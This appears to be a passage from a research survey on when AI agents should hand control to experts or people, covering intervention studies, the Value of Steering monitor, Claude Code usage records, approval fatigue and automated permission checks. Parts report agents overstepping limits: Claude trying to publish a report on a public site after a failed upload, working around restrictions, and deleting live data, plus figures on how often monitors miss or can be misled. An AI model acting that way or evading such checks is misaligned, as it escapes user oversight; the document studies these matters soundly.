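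On ALFWorld, Qwen3-80B alone succeeded in 68.3% of tasks and GPT-5.2 alone in 78.3%. With a budget of five calls to GPT-5.2, which then took about 15% of the steps, the pair succeeded in 80.8% and cost $16, compared with $45 for GPT-5.2 alone. When the calls came at random steps, the pair succeeded in 77.0%, so about 70% of the gain over Qwen3-80B alone came from having some help at all, and the rest from choosing the steps. Danesh and colleagues also found random handovers surprisingly hard to beat.

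Many of the calls came late in a run. The small model's confidence fell as it continued along a bad trajectory, so the threshold often triggered a call when it was too late to recover much.

### Accurate warnings that make an agent worse

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) show in *The Intervention Paradox* that a system can be much better at predicting failures than at preventing them. They trained a small language model, the critic, to predict whether an agent's run would fail. Its AUROC, the probability that a failed run gets a higher score than a successful one, was 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. When the critic expected a failure, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or added a warning to the agent's context.

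On HotpotQA, undoing actions lowered the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 from 64% to 38%. GLM-4.7, with the same critic, stayed at about 70%. The effect depends on how an agent reacts to an interruption as well as on the accuracy of the warning. Let p be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, r the share of those failures that the intervention turns into successes, and d the share of successes that it turns into failures. The success rate then changes by

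pr − (1 − p)d,

which is positive only if p > d/(r + d).

In a pilot test on 50 ALFWorld tasks, the agent, Qwen-3-8B, failed about 89% of the time. The intervention rescued 12% of the failures and spoiled 56% of the successes, so it should help only when the agent's failure rate is above 0.56/0.68, or 82%. For this agent, the formula predicts a gain of 4.5 points. In the full test of 202 tasks, the clearest gain was 2.8 points. At the same rates of rescue and spoiling, an agent that fails only 30% of the time would see its success rate drop by about 36 points. The pilot is a rough guide, though, because the agent succeeded in only about five of the 50 tasks per run, which is very little evidence for estimating how often the intervention spoils a success.

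Vasudev and colleagues estimated that intervening only in HotpotQA runs that were going to fail would raise success by just 4 to 8 points, depending on the agent, so better predictions would not have helped much. All the harm on HotpotQA came from interventions in the first two steps, when the agent often already had the right answer and gave it up. A rule that waited until after step 5 to intervene did about as well as the critic at its best threshold, but both did worse than leaving the agent alone.

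However, these interventions added no expertise, because a bare warning doesn't identify the problem and a second try uses the same model. An expert who could finish any task from any state would have r = 1 and d = 0, so the threshold would be zero.

### The same risk, with and without a remedy

How much a real expert can do after taking over depends on the state they inherit. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of failing in each of two states, and an expert who took over would succeed 90% of the time in the first and 20% in the second. If a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and quitting 0, and each handover subtracts 0.05, then carrying on has an expected value of −0.6 in both states. Handing over is worth 0.75 in the first state and −0.65 in the second. The agent should therefore hand over in the first and quit in the second, but a threshold on its risk of failure can't separate the two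 states because the risk is the same in both.

Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Control*, looked for such pairs by restoring the same ALFWorld states and trying each option: carry on, hand over to an expert program, or quit. Where the predicted risk was above 70%, handing over was the best choice in 46% of the states and quitting in 48%. Recalibrating the scores doesn't help, because it changes their values but not the order of the states. In one test, recalibration reduced the error in an agent's confidence from 0.463 to 0.006, but decisions based on that confidence were no better.

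Changing the training target did help. With the same inputs and the same type of model, a controller trained to predict failure fell short of the best option in each state by an average of 0.51, compared with 0.09 for one trained to predict the value of a handover. ThriftyDAgger's risk estimate is a prediction of failure, since it leaves out what the expert could still achieve.

The advantage held when GPT-5.4 replaced the expert program and completed each run it took over, whether or not it succeeded. On 300 new tasks, a controller based on the risk of failure handed over in 48% of runs, and 37% succeeded. A controller trained on the outcomes of all the options handed over in 35%, and 45% succeeded. Handing over every run led to 40% success, so GPT-5.4 was far from a perfect expert. The test doesn't show how much of the advantage came from good handovers and how much from good decisions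 to quit. The gains were small on maths problems and HotpotQA, where the only help was a second look from the agent's own model.

### Rerunning a task from every step

Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *From Uncertainty to Action*, took this approach much further. They recorded 1,864 runs by two agents, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.6-35B, on ALFWorld, WebShop (a simulated store) and AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated phone apps. They then went back to every step of every run except the last, inserted a correction, and let the agent continue to the end. They did this separately with four kinds of correction, which produced about 82,000 continuations:

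- The agent's own model reflects on what the task still requires.
- A critic checks the work in a copy of the environment and proposes a better next step.
- A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, writes the next action, and the agent carries it out.
- The agent's own model reads a note about mistakes it has often made on other tasks, then writes a diagnosis and advice. The note stays in the agent's context for the rest of the run.

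The value of a correction is the final score with it minus the final score without it. If the run would have succeeded without the correction, the value can only be zero or negative.

A benchmark such as HiL-Bench gives one result for each run, so it can't show whether a question was necessary for a success or which step offered the best chance to prevent a failure. Reruns compare different choices from the same starting point. They also reveal harm that a test on failed runs would miss. On AppWorld, a correction at a random step turned up to 14% of Gemma's successful runs and up to 32% of Qwen's into failures, depending on the kind of correction.

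Li and colleagues then examined 14 measures of uncertainty, all computed from the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to its output. Together, the measures distinguished failing runs from successful ones moderately well, with an AUROC of up to 0.73 on AppWorld, but they barely helped identify where in a run to step in. For advice based on the note, the researchers ranked the steps of each failed run by uncertainty and by the value of a correction at that step. The median correlation between the two rankings was 0.15 for the best measure, and the correlation was negative in at least a quarter of the runs for every measure.

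The best measure for this purpose was the probability the agent gave when asked whether its own step was correct. With Gemma, it was one of the worst measures at detecting failing runs, and with Qwen it was slightly worse than chance. A developer who chose a measure by how well it detected failures would have rejected it.

Finding the agent's mistake didn't identify the best step to correct either. In runs that a correction could save, the first step a judge marked as wrong usually came in the last third, while corrections worked best in the middle. The best step also depended on the kind of help. Two kinds of correction often rescued the same runs, but the correlation between their rankings of the steps never exceeded 0.19. The robot experiments on takeover timing were consistent with these results.

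### Value of Steering and a limit on harm

Li and colleagues used the reruns to train a monitor called Value of Steering, or VoS. At each step t, it estimates

V(t) = E[score with a correction at t − score without it | uncertainty so far].

The estimate comes from a regression that predicts the rerun results from all 14 measures. During a run, VoS triggers a correction at the first step where V reaches a threshold, θ. Alternatively, after a run, it finds the step with the highest V and restarts from there if that value reaches θ. The second method uses more information, but it works only if the agent's actions can be undone, which is possible in a simulated shop but may not be after a bank has sent a payment.

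VoS sets the threshold θ from successful training runs, which didn't need help. It records the highest value of V in each of these runs and chooses θ so that only a share α of the values exceed it. With 200 successful runs and α = 10%, corrections would disturb 20 of them. VoS tries values of α from 5% to 30% and keeps the one that scores best on the training tasks. ThriftyDAgger's budget limits all requests, including those in runs that are about to fail, while α limits only how many successful runs are disturbed, so a bad agent can get more help than a good one. The limit is an estimate, and VoS can exceed it on new tasks.

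The table gives scores in percent on new tasks, when VoS used the advice based on the note.

| | No correction | VoS after the run | VoS during the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 73.4 | 73.6 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 66.5 | 66.6 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 85.2 | 82.6 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 78.4 | 71.1 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 72.3 | 72.6 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 67.1 | 65.6 |

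VoS improved all 12 results, by 7.8 points on average. In 11 of them, it beat the best of five earlier methods that use uncertainty as a trigger, and the average lead was 2.9 points. Qwen's two results on ALFWorld account for nearly half of the total gain, and the average gain without them is 4.9 points. On AppWorld, Qwen gained only about one point.

The limit on harm mattered most where corrections were risky. Correcting every AppWorld run once would have lowered Qwen's score by 9.9 points. When Li and colleagues let VoS disturb any number of successful runs, its gain shrank in nine of the 12 settings. The training target also mattered. For Gemma on AppWorld, training the monitor to predict failure gave 69.3%, hardly more than the 69.0% without corrections, while training it on the reruns gave 73.4%.

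Some of the improvement does not come from the advice, because a failed run may succeed on a second try. Li and colleagues checked this by restarting from the same steps without a message. For Gemma on ALFWorld, VoS after the run gained 10.7 points, only 5.0 more than a restart without a message. Qwen's gain on AppWorld during the run disappeared in this comparison. Vasudev and colleagues' rates of rescue and harm may also partly reflect this randomness, since they come from comparing one run with another.

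The stronger model's help did not raise scores the most. With Gemma, its single actions raised scores by 1.5 to 5.5 points across the six settings, compared with 4.5 to 10.7 for advice from Gemma's own model and the note. This is probably because the note stayed in view for the rest of the run, while the stronger model acted only once. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* also found that one expert step was too short on TB-Dev, although it used the steps as training data. Letting the monitor choose among the four kinds of help at each step worked no better than always using the note.

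VoS takes a lot of work to set up because it needs a new set of reruns for each agent, benchmark and kind of help. Like KnowNo, it also needs the model's output probabilities. A single continuation can be misleading, because the same correction may work once and fail the next time. Zhang, Wan and colleagues repeated some of their continuations five times and found that the best choice changed in 4% of the ALFWorld states they checked and 8% of those in a science simulation. In most of those cases, the choice had been close.

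### Asking a person after repeated failures

Nearly all of these helpers were models, partly because reruns require so much help. Each kind of correction in Li and colleagues' experiment required about 20,500 interventions. At one a minute, a person would need more than 340 hours to provide a single kind. Models also respond immediately and have no other work to interrupt, so taking over one step at a time causes much less delay and disruption when the helper is a model than when it is a person. A stronger model can supply a missing skill but usually not a private fact, such as what the user means by a "quick" pit stop.

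Wang, He and Lu (2026), in *Requesting Expert Reasoning*, did use people. Their agent plays Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools. It divides a task into parts, and a part counts as failed if it takes too many steps. The agent tries to correct its own plan after each failure and asks for help when

number of failures in a row > n,

with n = 3 in the main experiment. Another language model then questions the expert and turns the answers into a plan. The expert provides information and never touches the controls.

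Ten experienced players each helped with 15 tasks. On hard tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, the agent succeeded in 10% of attempts alone and 82% with help. The expert spent an average of 79 seconds on each hard task, about 6% of the task's total time. The way the agent asked for help made a large difference. When the experts saw only a log of the agent's actions and their advice went straight into the plan, success on hard tasks was 68%, and the experts needed 310 seconds.

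Wang and colleagues also varied n. For the stone pickaxe, raising n from 1 to 3 reduced the expert's share of the time from nearly 30% to about 10%, but success fell sharply when n went above 3. For a wooden sword, which takes fewer steps, every attempt succeeded until n went above 5. The right n therefore differs between tasks, and longer tasks seem to need earlier help.

The study didn't compare the rule with any other gate, so it shows that asking was useful but not that three failures is a good signal. The 79 seconds start when the expert begins to read the question, so they exclude the switching delay. The agent also lacked some very basic knowledge (it tried to mine stone without a pickaxe), and an agent that already knew the game would have gained less from an expert.

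Counting failures requires no training data, token probabilities or reruns. It works when failures are visible and harmless, as when a game character wanders around looking for stone. But if an agent guesses what "quick" means, a wrong guess isn't counted as a failure. And if an agent's first mistake deletes a customer's records, the rule still lets it make three more mistakes before asking for help.

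## Usage records and tests of people who supervise coding agents

Researchers set up nearly all the handovers described so far. Companies that sell coding agents can instead count the handovers that happen in ordinary work, when the agent stops to ask a question or its user interrupts. Their records are huge but contain no reruns of the same task, so they can't show whether handing over at another moment would have been better.

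### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how people used Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. A turn starts when the agent begins work on a message and ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user interrupts. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but by January one turn in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

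In a sample of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. People also interrupted it more often as tasks grew more complex, but their interruptions increased more slowly than its questions. Claude Code stopped itself more often than people stopped it. The table gives the most common reasons for stopping, as classified by Claude.

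| Why Claude Code stopped | Share | Why people interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To offer a choice of approaches | 35% | To add technical context or a correction | 32% |
| To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% | The agent was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
| To request passwords or other access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
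| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Few of these interruptions resemble a person taking over from a robot. In about 14% of them, the user continued without the agent, which had not necessarily done anything wrong. A method such as RLIF, which treats every intervention as a penalty, would often penalise good work in those cases and in the 5% where the user changed the requirements.

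Anthropic interprets the rise in questions as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty. But it warns that Claude may be stopping at the wrong moments or asking unnecessary questions, and that product features such as Plan Mode may affect the figures. The rise could also occur because complex tasks give an agent more chances to stop. An agent that stopped at random at 1% of steps would stop in about 5% of five-step turns and 18% of twenty-step turns. The records also omit questions that the agent should have asked but didn't.

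### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action unless the user changed the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions.

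Someone who approves every action can stop a bad one by refusing it, so they have less need to interrupt. Experienced users seem to move from approving each action before it runs to watching and stepping in, much like the expert under an expert-gated rule. Anthropic concludes that they are still supervising. That is plausible, but they may also be giving the agent harder tasks, and people who reach 750 sessions probably differed from other users from the start. Interrupting can also stop a misguided rewrite halfway through, but a command that deletes a folder may finish before anyone reacts.

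The number of interruptions can also fall because the agent has improved and needs less correction, which makes it a poor measure of supervision. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

### A public record with fewer questions

For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish their logs. In the Claude Code sessions, the agent asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, and people interrupted it in 3.5% to 5.2%, depending on how much of the code it wrote. People therefore interrupted the agent more often than it asked for clarification, the reverse of Anthropic's result. It's hard to tell which result is more typical, because the *SWE-chat* users are early adopters, their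 data are mostly more recent than Anthropic's, and the two studies may count questions differently.

Users also pushed back after about 46% of prompts, by correcting the work, rejecting it or reporting a failure. This was roughly 15 times the rate at which the agent asked questions. The ratio doesn't measure how many more questions the agent should have asked, because a question wouldn't have prevented an ordinary programming error, and some people only discover what they want when they see a first version.

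### One dangerous command among routine requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports a direct test of whether people notice the actions that most need stopping, which none of these counts measure. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it would measure. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

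The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands. Auto mode, an automated check that uses a language model, blocked 89% of the same commands. The published totals also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Requiring approval from both the tester and auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but 5% of those it missed, where a second check would have been most useful.

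People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't report how it chose when each tester saw the command, so part of the drop could come from differences between testers. But the drop fits older research showing that people notice security warnings less the more often they see them.

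There are good reasons to doubt that the exact figures apply elsewhere. Anthropic tested its own product and used the results to justify making it the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, and developers who risked losing a week's work would probably read more carefully. The comparison also has no matching measure of false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%.

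Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who commented on the announcement in a post of the same title, accepts that constantly approving actions makes people careless. But he points out that auto mode still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of its defences against malicious instructions hidden in files or web pages. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives some outside support for the finding about people. It describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Most of the actions that exceeded the agent's authority went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them.

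Anthropic also compared ordinary sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because people chose their own mode and may have used each mode for different work.

### Approval fatigue

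This loss of attention as requests pile up is usually called approval fatigue. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, but that rate alone is weak evidence of carelessness, since most requests are harmless. An automated reviewer can't get tired, yet the one for OpenAI's Codex approves about 99% of the requests it receives, according to *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026). People's responses to the planted commands are much better evidence, because the right answer was always to refuse.

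People reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents, so they clearly aren't approving everything by reflex. A plan usually arrives before the work begins and explains the whole approach, while a permission prompt may show a single line of code. A plan also contains more to disagree with, so the higher rejection rate doesn't prove that people would spot a dangerous step in one.

A survey of 203 developers suggests a similar difference. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was similar among developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code (61%) and among the rest (67%), and the gap could easily be due to chance. Developers who had heard of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to often approve actions without close review than those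 who hadn't (70% against 43%).

The same developers said they intervened mainly because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), chosen a poor approach (54%) or changed too much (51%). Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command. These are self-reports, but together with the rejected plans they suggest that people are more useful for judging what the agent is trying to do than for screening individual commands. When asked where the agent should pause, 65% chose changes to critical or security-sensitive code and 57% chose ambiguous instructions.

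Attention alone wouldn't solve the problem, because many prompts don't contain enough information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but the script could contain anything.

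*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tested automated approvers on pairs of tasks with the same request and command, where a tool was harmful in one workspace and harmless in the other. Approvers that relied on the command's text blocked both versions alike. Predicting the command's effects reduced harm but not false alarms, while observing the effects reduced both. Even a well-rested person who saw only the command would have difficulty telling the two versions apart.

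### Blocking first and calling a person later

New Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans have started in auto mode since August. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the rule:

1. Reading files, editing files inside the project and most actions that the user has specifically allowed go ahead without a check.
2. A separate language model checks everything else. A quick filter clears most actions, and the model reasons at more length about those the filter flags.
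3. If the model blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.
4. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code calls the user and returns to manual approval. If the agent is running without a user interface, the process ends.

Auto mode's checking model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to approve something dangerous. In one case at Anthropic, Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and prompted the user for a decision.

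In an early evaluation, the check blocked only 0.4% of harmless actions but missed 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The model usually identified the danger but wrongly inferred consent. For instance, a request to "clean up" proposed changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic has since strengthened the check, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

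At a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent would take about 5,000 actions to collect 20 mistaken blocks, so a call to the user usually means that the agent keeps trying actions that the check blocks. The rule's weakness is that it counts only blocked attempts. If the check misses 17% of dangerous actions and its mistakes are independent, it blocks three dangerous attempts in a row only 57% of the time. The other 43% of the time, at least one gets through before the rule triggers a call. The mistakes probably aren't independent, because attempts at the same goal tend to be similar, but the example shows why calling the user after three blocks doesn't guarantee safety.

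### How this differs from a robot gate

ThriftyDAgger calls the expert as soon as the estimated risk crosses a threshold. Auto mode similarly assesses each action, but it blocks those it judges dangerous and calls a person only after repeated blocks. This works because a coding agent, unlike a moving car, can usually wait safely. The Minecraft agent also asked for help after several failures, but those failures had already happened, whereas auto mode counts commands it blocked before they ran.

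The two gates also detect different problems, since auto mode checks whether an action is harmful or unauthorised, not whether the task will fail. It would probably never block a wrong guess about a "quick" pit stop. Auto mode also has no test for when to return control, because the agent normally keeps control while the user gives permission or information.

Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *SAFETY SENTRY*, propose a check that is closer to a robot gate, since it can ask about a single uncertain action. A small model gives probabilities to acting, asking and refusing. It refuses if that option is at least as likely as either of the others. Otherwise, the agent acts if

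p(act) / (p(act) + p(ask)) ≥ τ,

and asks if not. With probabilities of 0.5 for acting, 0.3 for asking and 0.2 for refusing, the ratio is 0.625. The agent would act at a threshold of 0.6 and ask at 0.7. A higher τ catches more doubtful actions on paper, but it also produces more questions, and the August test suggests that people's answers could become less reliable as a result. Chen and colleagues measure unnecessary questions but not their effect on the person answering.

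A refusal also helps only if the agent respects it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) reports that Claude sometimes worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Salerno and colleagues, who interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115 more, recommend letting users distinguish rejecting one action from ruling out an entire approach.

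### Fewer interruptions in Codex and Cursor

Codex normally works in a sandbox, which limits the files it can change and whether it can use the internet. An automated reviewer approves or denies requests to act outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use, of which 9,280 stayed within the sandbox. Manual approval would have required a stop for each of the other 720, but the reviewer approved 713 of them. After the seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative four times and stopped to ask the user three times.

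These figures measure how many interruptions the system avoids, but not how many of the 713 approvals were mistakes. The reviewer denied 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. However, OpenAI's testers found ways to mislead it, and it never reviews harmful actions that stay inside the sandbox.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a block-count rule much like Claude Code's. Codex interrupts the turn after three denials in a row, or ten among the last 50 reviews. Any other result resets the count of consecutive denials, so the second limit is needed to stop an agent that mixes dangerous requests with routine ones. An agent denied once in every six reviews could still continue, because it would have at most nine denials in any 50. After a denial, Codex also tells the agent not to pursue the same outcome by another route.

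Sandboxes reduce interruptions in other products too. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland report in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents in the code editor Cursor stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. Anthropic found that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in its internal use. Neither figure shows whether people read the remaining prompts more carefully.

Supervisors may instead use the time to run more agents. In Cursor's most engaged group of users, 86.6% started a chat while another agent was running, compared with 25.2% of those between the median and the 90th percentile. Each remaining question may then reach someone busy with another agent, who would face the same switching delay as a person supervising several robots.
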